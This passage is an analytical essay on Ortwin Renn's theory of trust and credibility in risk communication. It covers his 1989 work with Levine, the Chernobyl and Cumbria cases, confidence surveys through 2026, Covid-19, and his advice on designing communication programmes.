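# Ortwin Renn on risk communication, credibility and trust in institutions

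## What Renn means by trust, confidence and credibility

Ortwin Renn (born 1951) is a German sociologist of risk who studies how people judge hazards, how institutions manage them, and what happens when people and institutions try to talk to each other. According to his CV, he took a doctorate in social psychology in 1980 while working at the research centre in Jülich, and moved to Clark University in Massachusetts in 1986. He later held a chair in environmental sociology at Stuttgart (1994 to 2021) and was scientific director of a sustainability institute in Potsdam (2016 to 2022).

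Renn's account of trust dates from his years at Clark. He and Debra Levine, also at Clark, set it out in *Trust and Credibility in Risk Communication* (1989), a paper they wrote for an October 1988 workshop at the Jülich centre, then a nuclear research establishment. *Credibility and trust in risk communication* (Renn and Levine 1991), a longer book chapter, covers the same ground. Their summary of the chapter gives more room to framing a message carefully and fitting it to its audience. In it, they also express the fairly modest hope that people who disagree with a decision may at least see that it came out of "open discussions and painful trade-offs".

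The fight over nuclear power prompted Renn and Levine's analysis. They thought it had moved politics from the old dispute over distributing wealth to a new one, between an industrial and an environmental camp, over which sources of danger a society should accept. Most people in that dispute have no laboratory and cannot hire a scientist to check the experts' rival claims, so they have to decide whom to believe. Chemicals raised the same difficulty. *Risk Communication for Chemical Product Risks* (Renn and Kastenholz, 2000), a background paper for an OECD workshop, reuses whole passages of the 1989 text to discuss them.

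Renn and Levine defined risk communication as "any purposeful exchange of information about health or environmental risks between interested parties", a definition they borrowed from a 1986 publication by Vincent Covello, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Paul Slovic. The exchange can concern how large a risk is, what it means, or what somebody proposes to do about it. The interested parties include government agencies, companies, unions, journalists and individual citizens. Renn and Levine applied the limit to health and the environment to the subject of a message and not to its effects, so if a warning about radiation sets off a political row, the row is part of what they study. Taken literally, the definition excludes a company's statements about job losses or privacy.

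### From trust to credibility

Renn and Levine define trust as a "generalized expectancy" that a message is true and reliable, and that its sender shows competence and honesty by giving accurate, objective and complete information. They reached this definition after reviewing five older ones, and it is narrower than some of them. The psychologist Morton Deutsch, for example, had defined trust as the confidence of finding in another person what one desires and not what one fears, which concerns how that person will behave rather than what they tell you. Later in the paper, Renn and Levine return to the wider sense, in which trusting somebody means leaving the choice of action to them and saving oneself the work of checking it. They argue that a modern society could not function without this kind of trust, because anyone who wanted total control over an institution would need as much expertise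 and time as the institution has.

A person who has trusted a source for a long time without disappointment comes to expect trustworthy information from it. Renn and Levine call this expectation confidence. Credibility is "the degree of shared and generalized confidence in a person or institution", and it depends on the record people believe the source has.

Someone who lives near a chemical plant shows trust when they believe the plant's notice about a leak. If the plant's notices turn out to be right for ten years, that person has confidence in the plant. When most of the town shares that confidence, the plant has credibility, and even newcomers will probably believe its next notice. People can therefore trust a new institution on its first day, but it cannot have credibility yet.

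Trust, confidence and credibility are all perceptions, so an honest and able institution can lack credibility and a fraudulent one can have it for a while. Renn and Levine add that these perceptions depend partly on whether the institution does the job society has given it and responds to what the public asks of it.

### Five components, and how one makes up for another

Renn and Levine divide trust into five components, which they put together from earlier researchers' lists:

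- perceived competence, the technical expertise that people ascribe to a message or its source;
- objectivity, the absence of bias as others see it;
- fairness, the acknowledgement and adequate representation of all relevant points of view;
- consistency, how far past experience lets people predict the source's arguments and behaviour;
- faith, the impression that the source showed good will in composing the information.

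A source need not do well on all five, because a surplus in one can offset a lack in another. Fairness and faith can substitute for objectivity, and competence and faith can substitute for each other. Consistency is the exception, because although a source can sometimes win trust without it, persistent inconsistency destroys trust. People who get different responses in the same situation no longer know what to expect.

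The rule has no weights, so nobody can work out how much fairness is needed to make up for a given lack of objectivity. At least one of the trade-offs has some experimental support. In the persuasion research that Renn and Levine reviewed, people could still believe a speaker they knew had a vested interest, provided that the information seemed fair to possible counterarguments and came with technical authority. Renn and Levine warn that most research of this kind used students in laboratories, and that many of the experiments date from the 1950s and 1960s, when experts persuaded people more easily.

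Suppose a hypothetical pesticide maker announces that its product is safe at the permitted dose. Everybody knows that the company profits from that answer, so it cannot establish its objectivity. It can still say openly that it wants to convince people. Renn and Levine found this usually more persuasive than hiding the intent, because audiences left to guess suspect a hidden agenda. The company can also admit its interest and justify it by an economic function, such as protecting harvests. Finally, it can describe the studies its critics rely on and respond to them. Candour about the motive builds faith, and a proper answer to the critics builds fairness. If the toxicology is also decent, the two may be enough for people to trust the company.

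Suppose the company withdraws the product in one country over a residue that it calls harmless in a neighboring country. There may be a good legal reason, but the audience still sees two answers to one question. If this keeps happening, strength in other qualities won't make up for it. Renn and Levine also report that when somebody publicly challenges a source's expertise, people look for other ways to judge the source, including the interests they suspect it has. The company's competence may therefore count least during a dispute over its expertise, when the company needs it most.

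Using fairness as a substitute for objectivity also has a drawback, which Renn and Kastenholz described eleven years later. They observe that in complex matters, people tend to think a regulator is objective if its proposals fall midway between the extreme demands. The midpoint can be wrong. If one group calls a substance harmless and another calls it deadly, the evidence may almost wholly support one of them, and a regulator that follows the evidence will then look biased.

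### Five levels

Renn and Levine place the message and its sender inside a larger scheme of five levels, each nested in the next:

1. trust in a message;
2. confidence in the communicator as a person;
3. confidence and credibility that come from the institution's image;
4. confidence and credibility that come from the institution's performance;
5. the social climate, meaning the general readiness to trust institutions.

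Prompt disclosure and admitting uncertainty make a message more credible, while jargon harms its credibility. Communicators gain credibility by responding to people's emotions and by having some personal stake in the issue, presumably because a speaker who lives near a plant, for example, shares the audience's risk. An institution's image includes its prestige and whether its motives look altruistic or self-serving. Its performance is what it delivers, and Renn and Levine think this matters more for credibility than any public relations. The climate depends on factors such as recessions, scandals and whether people believe that checks and balances work.

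Repeated failures spread distrust up these levels. If a company reports a spill late once, people disbelieve that report. If it keeps reporting late, they stop believing its spokesman and then think worse of the company, and when enough companies do this, people lose trust in institutions in general. Distrust at the higher levels also limits what anyone at the lower levels can achieve. In a bad climate, people assume by default that a communicator means to betray them, whatever he is about to say.

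Renn and Levine cite American survey results, taken from the political scientists Seymour Martin Lipset and William Schneider, that show how this might look in practice. Respondents thought worse of "public utilities" than of their own local utility company. They may have remembered no bad news about the local company, or they may have been content with their own service and assumed, from the media and acquaintances, that people elsewhere fared worse. If the second explanation is right, all the country's utilities could face a credibility crisis even if every one of them performed perfectly.

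The scheme is imprecise in places. Renn and Levine write that consistent violations will "eventually" affect the next level, but they do not indicate how many it takes. They also seem inconsistent about how forgiving people are in a good climate. Early in the paper, they describe trust in a new source as a credit that the source may easily lose by abusing it. Later, they write that people in a good climate may forgive some abuse. Perhaps new institutions lose the credit more quickly than established ones, but they do not say so.

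### The list of 2022

Renn returned to the subject after two years of Covid-19 in *Vertrauen als Grundlage einer erfolgreichen institutionellen Risikokommunikation* ("Trust as the basis of successful institutional risk communication", 2022). He writes that the German government, business and public united in the first wave but grew to distrust one another in the second and third. He now lists openness, sincerity, empathy, fairness and competence as the cornerstones of trust.

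Two of the earlier terms remain, but their meanings have changed. Fairness used to describe a message that did justice to all sides, and now means having clear rules for gathering information and giving access to it, for choosing between options, and for reviewing the result. Competence now includes knowledge of social values and of what different groups want, as well as of science and risk management.

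The list no longer includes objectivity, consistency or faith, though sincerity and empathy cover much of the good will in "faith". Sincerity includes honesty about where information comes from, how good it is, and what the speaker feels. Empathy extends to protecting people in danger and apologising for mistakes. Openness means being ready to take up new topics, deal with everyone who might be affected, and let outsiders see how decisions are made. Renn and Levine had already recommended in 1989 that institutions be open and speakers show empathy, but they did not count either quality as a component of trust.

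The loss of consistency is harder to understand, since it was the one component whose persistent absence could undo all the others, and Renn and Kastenholz still repeated that rule in 2000. Clear decision rules would restore some predictability, but an institution could satisfy the whole new list and still change its advice every month. Renn may have dropped consistency because honest advice in a pandemic may have to change that often, but he gives no reason. He also no longer mentions components offsetting one another. He describes the five cornerstones as rules of the game between people, and breaking them puts trust at risk.

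The order of the terms has also reversed. In 1989 credibility came last, as the product of trust and confidence that many people had built up over years. In 2022 Renn treats credibility as the basis of trust, and calls a source credible if it gives information that is true to the best of its knowledge and does not disguise its intentions. Read literally, the new definition describes how a source behaves, while the old one described what the public thinks of it. The old definition is more useful for asking why people disbelieve an honest institution, because under the new one such an institution is credible whether or not anyone believes it.

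### Do people make these distinctions?

Renn compiled both lists from other people's research, and the later one partly from his own practice. Neither came out of a test.

Peters, Covello and McCallum (1997), in *The determinants of trust and credibility in environmental risk communication*, tested six hypotheses against survey data. The data supported the most important one, that trust and credibility depend on three perceptions: knowledge and expertise, openness and honesty, and concern and care. These match the 2022 list rather well and the 1989 list less well, since objectivity and consistency have no obvious place among them. Peters and colleagues also found that defying a negative stereotype was key to improving trust and credibility. That would complicate the idea of offsetting, because the pesticide maker might gain more from showing unexpected care than from showing more of the expertise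 people already assumed it had.

A British survey raises further doubts about Renn's lists. In *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003) examined how people saw government regulation of five risks: climate change, radiation from mobile phones, radioactive waste, genetically modified food and genetic testing (Ipsos, *Trust In The Government Low*). Interviewers visited 1,547 people at home in July 2002, and about 300 answered the detailed questions on each risk. Poortinga and Pidgeon used principal-component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions along which many answers vary together, and found two. The first was general trust, which included competence, care, fairness and openness. The second was scepticism about how risk policies come about and how government carries them out. The same two dimensions appeared in all five samples.

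A respondent who thought the government competent generally thought it fair and caring too. Factor analyses in *The dimensionality of trust relevant constructs in four institutional domains* found a similar pattern. Positive judgments of an institution were hard to tell apart from one another, but they often separated from negative ones. In one of the studies, twelve of the correlations between factors exceeded 0.9, though in another only three exceeded 0.8.

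The correlated answers in these surveys do not rule out the compensation rule, because the surveys record settled opinions about institutions, while the rule concerns a particular source that is strong on one component and weak on another. If people hold only one overall impression, though, it is unclear how one component could make up for another. In RAND's *The Drivers of Institutional Trust and Distrust*, the reasons respondents gave most often for trusting institutions were competence, integrity, performance, accuracy and relevance, and the weight of each differed between institutions. Twyman, Harvey and Harries, in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, also treat an adviser's motives and competence as separate factors in whether advice about risk has any effect. It seems safer to use Renn's components as a checklist for institutions than as a description of how people judge them.

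Scepticism has no counterpart in either of his lists. It varies independently of general trust, so a person can think a regulator competent and well-meaning and still doubt how it makes its policies. Poortinga and Pidgeon used the two dimensions to build a typology running from full trust to deep distrust, and argued that in many situations a society may be better off with critical but involved citizens. This is a reason not to treat trust as something to maximise. It is only a limited objection to Renn and Levine, who had warned in 1989 that trust offers "ample opportunities for misuse" and that people keep testing it for that reason.

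## How institutions lose trust and regain it

Renn and Levine draw on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described trust as a way of reducing complexity, when they argue that trust saves effort. A patient who trusts a hospital does not have to work out everything that could go wrong in surgery, or watch the surgeon. The hospital also benefits, because it does not have to justify every step of procedures its patients do not understand. Renn and Levine regard this freedom as the practical value of credibility to an institution.

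When people conclude that an institution has abused their trust, they go back to controlling it by asking for inspections, approval at each stage, or a part in the decisions. Renn and Levine think such controls can replace trust only in part, presumably because the people exercising them soon run short of time and expertise. Distrust therefore takes up time and expertise even when the institution deserves it. It also tends to shift trust to other institutions. In the American surveys Renn and Levine reviewed, people who lost confidence in government gained confidence in business, and vice versa, as if they wanted one to monitor the other.

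### Judging claims one cannot check

Renn and Levine use the elaboration-likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the late 1970s, to explain how people decide whom to believe. A person on the central route examines each argument and weighs the pros and cons. A person on the peripheral route forms an opinion from cues, such as the speaker's looks and reputation, what the majority seems to think, the number of arguments, or a single word like "dump". People take the central route when they care about the issue and can follow the message without distraction, and otherwise rely mostly on cues.

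A communicator usually addresses both kinds of listener at once, and advertising tricks that attract casual listeners may offend those who want arguments. Renn and Levine add that the two routes are ideal types and that real people mix them.

The model has a gap where technical risks are concerned. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant may care a great deal and have a free evening to read the safety report, and still be unable to tell whether the toxicology is right. In 2022 Renn started from this problem. Journalists, he writes, tend to set rival judgments side by side without checking them, so that the same substance appears as anything from harmless to highly dangerous. Plausibility is a poor guide when causes are complex, which leaves the credibility of the source. He sees three ways in which people then respond:

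- They rely on one source they have long trusted, as a loyal union member might believe whatever the union announces. Renn thinks this group is shrinking and points to the growing number of swing voters, although loyalty may be rising again at the ideological fringes.
- They trust nobody. Since general distrust does not tell anyone what to do, these people try to avoid the risk altogether or want the authorities to ban its source, which Renn calls a longing for zero risk. He thinks this group is growing. Its members often end up trusting populists, who win them over with a few true statements that other politicians had kept quiet about.
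- They shift between sources according to peripheral cues, including suspected interests, rhetorical skill, a likeable manner and clothes. Renn thinks most people do this.

Renn worries most about people shifting their trust from one expert to another. They judge experts by cues that have little to do with whether a claim is true, and consultants train their clients to display those cues. Somebody may believe a reassuring toxicologist on Monday and an alarming one on Thursday, and one of them will contradict what that person already thought. Eventually, people no longer know what is true. If the danger could affect them personally, their uncertainty turns into fear, and Renn thinks that a diffuse fear paralyses people instead of teaching them anything.

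This explanation is plausible, but he does not measure the three groups, and the behavior of swing voters is rather weak evidence of how people treat toxicologists. The general claim has better support. Weber, Lee and Kosson (2026), in *Communicating Risk in the Age of Misinformation*, reviewed 69 studies and concluded that people often rely on trust in place of technical understanding. One of those studies suggests that people with little expertise of their own do this most.

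### Why good communication is not enough

Renn and Levine argue that even if people judge institutions by cues, better cues will not win them over for long. Communication can correct mistaken beliefs about an institution's record and lower excessive expectations, but it cannot close a real gap between what people expect and what they think they got. An institution that fails the public may therefore face a credibility crisis even if it is completely honest about its failures. A water company that promptly reports every contamination, for example, will still lose its customers' confidence because it has not given them the clean water they expect.

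How far an institution falls short depends on what people expect of it as well as how it performs. Many agencies that manage risks have a narrower mandate than the public supposes, so people may blame them for failing at jobs they never had. Institutions that claim to serve a common interest, such as public health, start with more trust but disappoint people more when they do badly. People more readily forgive mistakes by an institution they like, whereas one they dislike has to rely on its record.

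Renn and Levine list what case studies had linked to the erosion of credibility:

- incompetence and poor performance;
- incomplete or dishonest information, and withholding information;
- obscure or hidden decision-making;
- denying obvious problems;
- denying vested interests.

They then list what can strengthen credibility:

- good performance;
- fast responses to public requests;
- agreement with values that people hold in high esteem;
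- being available to outsiders;
- clear and focused information;
- flexibility in a crisis or when the public makes new demands;
- showing that the public controls the institution's performance and spending.

Both lists come from a review of other people's surveys and case studies. Renn and Levine did not run experiments to test which items matter most, or whether what builds credibility also restores it after a scandal. Most of the entries on erosion concern hiding something, which does not quite fit the thesis. Concealment may count as a failure to do what the public expects, but then "performance" covers nearly everything an institution does, and the thesis becomes harder to refute.

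Renn and Levine's most concrete advice on repairing trust is that companies should respond generously. Drug and chemical firms had regained public confidence by withdrawing a product when only a tiny fraction of it was contaminated, and Renn and Levine conclude that overreacting to public requests "never hurts". A collection of success stories doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They also warn that public agencies can anger taxpayers by spending too much on communication.

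More recent research gives communication a larger role. Weber and colleagues found that openness, empathy and shared values strengthen trust more than claims of expertise do. In one study they reviewed, empathetic and open communication after the Fukushima nuclear disaster raised public confidence in science, while purely factual communication did not rebuild trust. This does not refute the thesis, because claiming to be an expert is different from doing the job well. Also, 33 of the 43 quantitative studies were one-off surveys, which cannot show whether people trust an agency because it is open or call it open because they already trust it. Five were experiments, and only one followed people over time.

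### Chernobyl across Europe

The accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986 spread fallout over much of Europe. Rain brought down far more in some places than in others, so the right precautions varied from district to district. About a year later, in *Public responses to Chernobyl*, Renn compared how different countries had coped and judged that most European governments had probably handled the crisis disastrously. Germany would have banned milk that was on sale in France and Switzerland. Within Germany, the state of Hesse would have banned milk that Bavaria allowed. Officials quoted radiation in several different units and could not explain why the rules differed.

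A few people overreacted, for instance by digging up their topsoil or taking overdoses of potassium iodide, but most did little. Early German results indicated that people in the areas with the most fallout took no more precautions than anyone else.

This did not ruin Germans' trust in their government, although the performance thesis implies that it should have. Around 60% of the 1,965 people in a national survey found the federal government and the nuclear research centres at least partly trustworthy on Chernobyl. In French and Italian polls, 70% or more distrusted their governments. Renn notes that trust was already low in both countries and that their tight control of information may have lowered it further. "Partly trustworthy" is an undemanding standard, and German institutions may have been relying on trust they had earned earlier. Still, the German result suggests that one badly handled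 crisis does not always use up that trust.

More than 70% of the Germans surveyed wanted to ban or at least freeze nuclear energy, including many who felt no threat to their own health. Renn thinks their opposition was partly displaced frustration with confusing advice. He may be right, but a reactor accident is reason enough to oppose nuclear energy.

The survey also shows that trust does not guarantee that people follow advice. Almost a third of respondents trusted both the pro-nuclear establishment and its anti-nuclear critics. A quarter trusted only the critics, a fifth only the establishment, and 15% neither. People who trusted both camps heard contradictory recommendations, which Renn thinks added to the confusion. More trust would not have helped them much unless the two camps had agreed on what to do.

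Suspected interests seem to have mattered too. According to Renn, people followed official recommendations more often in countries where they did not see the government as a party to the nuclear dispute. Public concern in Italy peaked when people learned that the same agency licensed nuclear plants and controlled public safety. Denmark had given up its nuclear programme, and its government was not accused of playing down the danger, even though its precautions were among the least strict. Renn concluded that the body handling an emergency should be separate from the one that licenses or promotes nuclear power. The comparison is only suggestive, because he gives no compliance figures by country and the countries also received different amounts of fallout.

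### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

For *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Brian Wynne interviewed hill farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, where thunderstorms had washed radioactive caesium onto the pastures. Scientists and ministers at first dismissed any effects. On 20 June 1986 the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, with the assurance that the ban would last about three weeks. It then extended the ban indefinitely. The restrictions initially covered some 500 Cumbrian farms, and 150 were still restricted when Wynne wrote.

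The scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium. The hills have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass took it up again and the sheep kept eating contaminated grass. Officials advised farmers to keep their lambs until caesium levels fell. Farmers who did so ran short of grazing and could lose their compensation because they had not sold in time.

The wrong forecast fits Renn and Levine's thesis well enough, but the farmers also resented how the scientists behaved. The scientists had given their assurances without qualification and never admitted a serious mistake. They also ignored what the farmers knew. In one experiment, they fenced sheep into plots to test whether bentonite, a mineral, would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when penned in, and the scientists later quietly abandoned the experiment for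 that reason. One official suggested feeding the sheep straw, which a farmer told Wynne no sheep would eat.

The affected area lay close to the Sellafield nuclear complex, formerly called Windscale, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same hills. Many farmers suspected that the new contamination came from there too. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes clearly showed that it came from Chernobyl. When Wynne asked the farmers why they did not believe this, many of them talked about the secrecy after the 1957 fire. He first thought they were changing the subject, then realised that they were answering him. Scientists later acknowledged that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

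This fits poorly with Renn's account of how people judge sources. In 2022 Renn listed suspected interests with gestures and clothing as cues that reveal little about whether a claim is true. The farmers judged the authorities by their suspected interests, past conduct and reaction to criticism, and came closer to the truth than the official line did. Wynne treats these as rational criteria for judging science. He seems right, at least for people who have watched an institution for thirty years, because a past cover-up, unlike clothing, is evidence about whether to believe the next reassurance.

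The case also shows a difficulty with the advice to give clear, unequivocal information. After Chernobyl, contradictory instructions confused people in Germany, but scientists in Cumbria lost credibility by claiming certainty they did not have. An institution can probably avoid both problems by telling people clearly what to do now and how likely that advice is to change.

Wynne raises a more basic objection, citing Renn among others. He thinks researchers are wrong to treat trust as a measurable quantity that people have. Trust grows out of social relationships and people's sense of who they are. The farmers distrusted the nuclear authorities, but they had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield and needed to believe the plant was safe, so they kept their doubts out of media interviews. An attitude survey might have recorded them as "don't knows". When such people finally protest,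 officials see a sudden change of mood, although the doubts may have been there for decades.

### Confidence surveys since 1973

Wynne's warning applies to the figures that Renn and Levine printed from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. It asks whether people have a great deal of confidence, only some, or hardly any in those running various institutions. AP-NORC's *Major declines in the public's confidence in science* (2023) reports the 2022 answers. The shares with a great deal of confidence were:

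| Institution | 1973 | 1986 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 54% | 46% | 34% |
| Scientific community | 37% | 39% | 39% |
| Major companies | 29% | 24% | 15% |

Renn and Levine wrote that confidence had declined in every institution, but their table shows that confidence in science rose slightly over the period. They also wrote that Watergate had improved confidence because Congress and the press had dealt with it successfully. In 1974 confidence rose for most institutions in the table, including the press, but it fell from 23% to 17% for Congress and fell again the next year.

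*Assessing socio-economic disparities in the level of trust*, a study in a student journal, gives a later figure for medicine of 25% in 2024. The exact number is doubtful because the study covers only Black and White respondents and its separate results for the two groups do not match the total. For science, Pearson (2026), in *The surprising truth about trust in science*, reports that the share of people with at least some confidence has stayed above 80% for fifty years. The decline is mainly in how strongly people trust science.

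Small differences between surveys can affect the results. Another poll that Renn and Levine cite put confidence in medicine at 43% in 1976, when the General Social Survey put it at 54%. The General Social Survey added web interviews to its face-to-face ones in 2022, which may account for some of the recent change. Gallup (2026) uses a different question and combines its two most favourable answers. In June 2026 it put confidence in the medical system at 28%, down from 36% two years earlier, and confidence in technology companies at 20%, down from 27%. Confidence in big business was 17%.

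### Covid-19

Renn blames the breakdown of German solidarity after the first wave of Covid-19 chiefly on how people communicated about the risks and the measures against them. This may still be compatible with the view that performance matters most, and he insists in the same article that institutions must deliver what people expect. Renn points out that the data on the pandemic were ambiguous and that people weighed health, freedom and the economy differently, so there was no simple way to judge the measures. If people cannot see for themselves whether a lockdown worked, their opinion of the government's performance will depend heavily on how the government explains it.

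He also writes that the German public continued to find scientists and expert agencies, such as the Robert Koch Institute, highly credible. He cites German survey research on trust during the pandemic but gives no percentages. Surveys from other countries can show whether the pattern was general, but they cannot confirm what happened in Germany.

The timing was similar in the United States, where the share with a great deal of confidence in science was 48% in both 2018 and 2021 and dropped to 39% in 2022, according to AP-NORC. But science did lose trust there. Pew Research Center surveys, which Pearson cites, found that the share of Americans confident that scientists act in the public's interest fell from 87% in 2020 to 73% in 2023. Pew's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* reported in January 2026 that it had recovered only to 77%. In Britain, Pearson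 reports, the share who trust science "a lot" fell from 63% in 2020 to 34% in a survey published in April 2026, although 84% still had at least some trust. Renn's claim may hold for Germany, or it may hold only for moderate trust. He also wrote in early 2022, before some of these losses appeared.

The American decline came mainly from Republicans. AP-NORC found that the share of Republicans with a great deal of confidence in science halved between 2018 and 2022, while the share of Democrats ended up about where it had started. Some of the gap between the parties reflects people changing party. The political scientist James Druckman told Pearson that groups with little trust in science had moved towards the Republicans and groups with more trust towards the Democrats. Such moves cannot explain why confidence fell overall.

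The performance thesis alone doesn't easily explain the split, because both parties were judging the same scientists on the same record. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a specialist in science communication, suggests in Pearson's article that people often object to the policies that follow from the science rather than to the science itself. Someone who thinks the government should not regulate their behavior may count an effective mask rule as a failure. Gallup also finds that Americans' confidence in institutions now varies with who holds political power, so an agency could improve its work considerably without many of its critics noticing until after an election.

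## How to design a risk communication programme

Because people judge an institution mainly by its performance, Renn and Levine concluded that a good communication programme should "not start with communication at all". The organisation first reviews whether its own structure lets outsiders look in and take part. It then finds out what the public is worried about and what kind of dispute it is in, before it writes a message, chooses channels, sends the message and tests how people respond. Renn and Levine ranked these steps by importance as well as by time, and warned that an organisation can follow all of them and still fail.

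Suppose a city company wants to build a waste incinerator. Renn and Levine would have it begin with changes such as inviting public groups to board meetings and giving citizens seats on the boards that oversee the plant or plan for emergencies. The company may like these changes less than a leaflet about filters, which is probably where its press office would begin. It would also hold open days and send staff to work on community projects. It would publish its emission figures automatically and uncensored, in newspapers or on a public display, because a company that picks which figures to release gets little credit for the good ones.

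Renn and Levine hoped that such measures could build trust locally, even in a distrustful society. The evidence they cited, Americans' better opinion of their local institutions, is as ambiguous here as it was for the utilities.

### Three levels of debate

Renn and Levine adapted a scheme by Steve Rayner and Robin Cantor to sort debates about risk by what people are worried about. A technical debate is about how likely the damage is and how large it could be. An institutional debate is about whether the people in charge can handle the risk, and who bears it and who benefits. A value debate is about how people want to live and where society should be heading.

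Rayner and Cantor thought that uncertainty and the stakes of the decision both rise as debate moves from technical questions to values. Renn and Levine replaced these with complexity and intensity of conflict. They reasoned that the stakes can be high even in a dispute about facts, where shared rules of scientific method limit the conflict, and that some societies hold their world views with hardly any uncertainty.

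The table applies the scheme to the incinerator. The tools in the last column come from Renn and Kastenholz, who added them in 2000.

| Debate | What residents ask | What earns trust | Who should speak or take part | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | How much dioxin will it emit? | Scientific evidence | Technical experts | Pre-tested brochures, videos, lectures |
| Institutional | Will the company run it properly, and why in our district? | Competent management and openness | Senior managers, outside inspectors | Site tours, open books, meetings with critics |
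| Value | Should the city burn waste at all? | Agreement on underlying values | Stakeholder groups, moral authorities, opinion leaders | Round tables, mediation, citizen panels |

Scientists and agencies are most comfortable with technical debates, but Renn and Levine thought that real conflicts rarely take this form. Renn and Kastenholz observed that agencies therefore tend to recast value conflicts as institutional or technical ones. Residents who think the city should produce less waste, for example, then have to argue about dioxin because nobody will discuss anything else. The company may win that argument and gain nothing, since the residents never objected to the dioxin.

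Renn and Levine considered it bad to ignore a value concern and worse to answer it with technical or legal arguments. They did not explain why, but presumably a company that gives a technical answer is treating the objection as a factual mistake, so residents conclude that it either did not understand them or did not want to. They also have no reason to be impressed by the company's expertise, because how much waste a city ought to produce is not a technical question.

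Renn and Levine use Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear energy as their example of a value debate that ended well. The dispute had been as heated as any in Europe. In their account, the referendum produced a consensus that limited the growth of nuclear power and defined how far the country could legitimately use it. Swedes could then discuss technical and organisational solutions without every discussion turning into a fight over ways of life. Renn and Levine concluded that such solutions only work if a debate never becomes one about values, or if most of the interested public has settled the disagreement over values.

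The Swedish referendum is a rather weak example, because referendums also produce losers and Renn and Levine do not explain why the losers in Sweden accepted the result. They admitted that value debates are hard to test empirically and that each is too specific to generalise from. Renn and Kastenholz were less hopeful, and wrote that many value conflicts cannot be resolved and end in a compromise or a majority vote.

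Most people cannot check the evidence in a technical debate, so Renn and Levine suggested moving the debate to the level of institutions or values, where common sense and experience are enough to take part. This is the opposite of what they admired in Sweden. Their other suggestion, independent checks that guarantee scientific scrutiny, seems better for a question that really is technical, because it keeps the debate technical.

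### Message, speaker, institution and climate

Once the company knows which debate it is in, it can write its message. Renn and Levine's advice is to explain what risk analysis is for, how the company reached its decision and what its record is, so that people can see the trade-offs. The company should state its conclusions openly instead of leaving the audience to infer them. Like the pesticide maker, it should also admit and justify its own interest. It might say that it earns money on every tonne it burns, and that the city asked for the plant because the city's landfill is full.

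The speaker should talk as a person rather than as an institutional spokesperson, and show some compassion for the audience. Renn and Levine thought people would grasp probabilities more easily if the speaker related them to household budgets or consumer products. They ruled out advertising gimmicks, sweeping generalisations and negative labels for opponents.

Renn and Levine recommended that the institution as a whole accept external control, involve the public and collect feedback in an organised way. They wanted it to be both cost-effective and open to public demands. These goals often conflict because hearings and inspections cost money. Renn and Levine said only that institutions must treat the goals as complementary, which is not very helpful to a manager with a fixed budget.

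A single communicator cannot improve the social climate, but large organisations and trade associations can affect it. Renn and Levine suggested that these organisations and associations accept and even endorse outside checks on their power, and respond early to new public demands. They also thought governments would gain credibility by appearing prepared for long-term threats instead of constantly managing crises.

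### How the advice changed after 1988

Renn's earlier advice was mostly about wording. It consists of ten guidelines from 1988, which he re-edited soon afterwards in *Concepts and guidelines for risk communication*. He told institutions to be clear about what they want, simplify as far as accuracy allows, put the simple points first and tailor the message to each audience. In his view, the rule experts break most often is to anticipate what the audience wants to know. They try to teach the whole subject, although most people have "neither the desire nor the time to become nuclear engineers". People want to know what could happen to them and under what circumstances, what would reduce the risk, and what the authorities are doing about it.

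Under the more specific guidelines, an institution that has to respond before it has reached a position should admit that it needs more time, since false certainty may need correcting later. Communicators should explain every numerical probability in words. They may compare risks to illustrate a small number, but only if the public regards the risks as comparable, and never to argue that people should accept a risk. A company would break both rules if it told its neighbours to stop complaining because living beside an incinerator is safer than smoking.

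The 2000 OECD background paper expanded the ten guidelines to sixteen. Most of the additions, such as matching the message to the level of debate, came from Renn's 1989 paper with Levine. The 2000 paper's larger contributions were the tools in the table, rules for running a discussion with stakeholders, and a demand for proper evaluation.

Renn and Kastenholz wanted such a discussion to have a clear mandate, a timetable, a neutral facilitator and equal rights for all participants. The organisers must not have already made the decision. They need not adopt the participants' recommendations, but they must explain any departure from them to the participants. Participants should also refrain from moralising about one another, because somebody who has called the other side's position immoral cannot compromise without losing face. They may still use ethical arguments, such as fairness to future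 generations.

Renn and Kastenholz recommended evaluating a campaign by measuring the audience's knowledge, attitudes and behavior before and after it, and comparing them with a control group that the campaign did not reach. They advised organisations to plan the evaluation before the campaign starts, and preferably to hire outsiders to do it. This is good advice, and it would have been useful to test the guidelines themselves this way, since Renn and Kastenholz conceded that they rest largely on common sense, expert judgment and personal experience.

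The German ERiK project, on which Renn also worked, turned risk communication into a procedure with several steps. BfR, Germany's federal risk assessment institute, says it funded the project jointly with the environment ministry. It published the report in 2005 with a training CD-ROM, so officials could learn a procedure instead of reading a list of principles.

By 2022 Renn had become much less confident in brochures. He wrote that they can remind people what to do but hardly ever convince critics, and that even question-and-answer sessions rarely create trust, because participants tend to pick out the arguments that suit them. He recommended working through networks that people already trust, such as religious congregations, clubs and neighbourhood groups. When the leaders of a club pass on a message, they show that they support it, and the institution that wrote it gains some of their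 credibility. Renn cited research that institutions become more credible when they cooperate with trusted partners.

Renn also wanted citizens to help write disaster plans and crisis measures, with real influence over their content. He warned that a yes-or-no choice tends to polarise people. As an example of involvement, he cited the citizens' council in Baden-Württemberg, where randomly selected residents advised the state government on its Covid-19 measures.

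The third recommendation, to hold to scientific evidence, is much sharper in tone than anything in the earlier papers. Renn rejected the idea that knowledge is merely a social construction with no general standard of truth, and wrote that people who loudly denied the danger of the virus had put many lives at risk. He argued that scientific organisations, regulators and the media should jointly insist that only claims based on evidence can guide action. In 1989 he and Levine had mostly worried that institutions did not listen to the public, but after two years of the pandemic he seems to have been at least as worried about the other sources the public was listening to.

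### Participation and perceived openness

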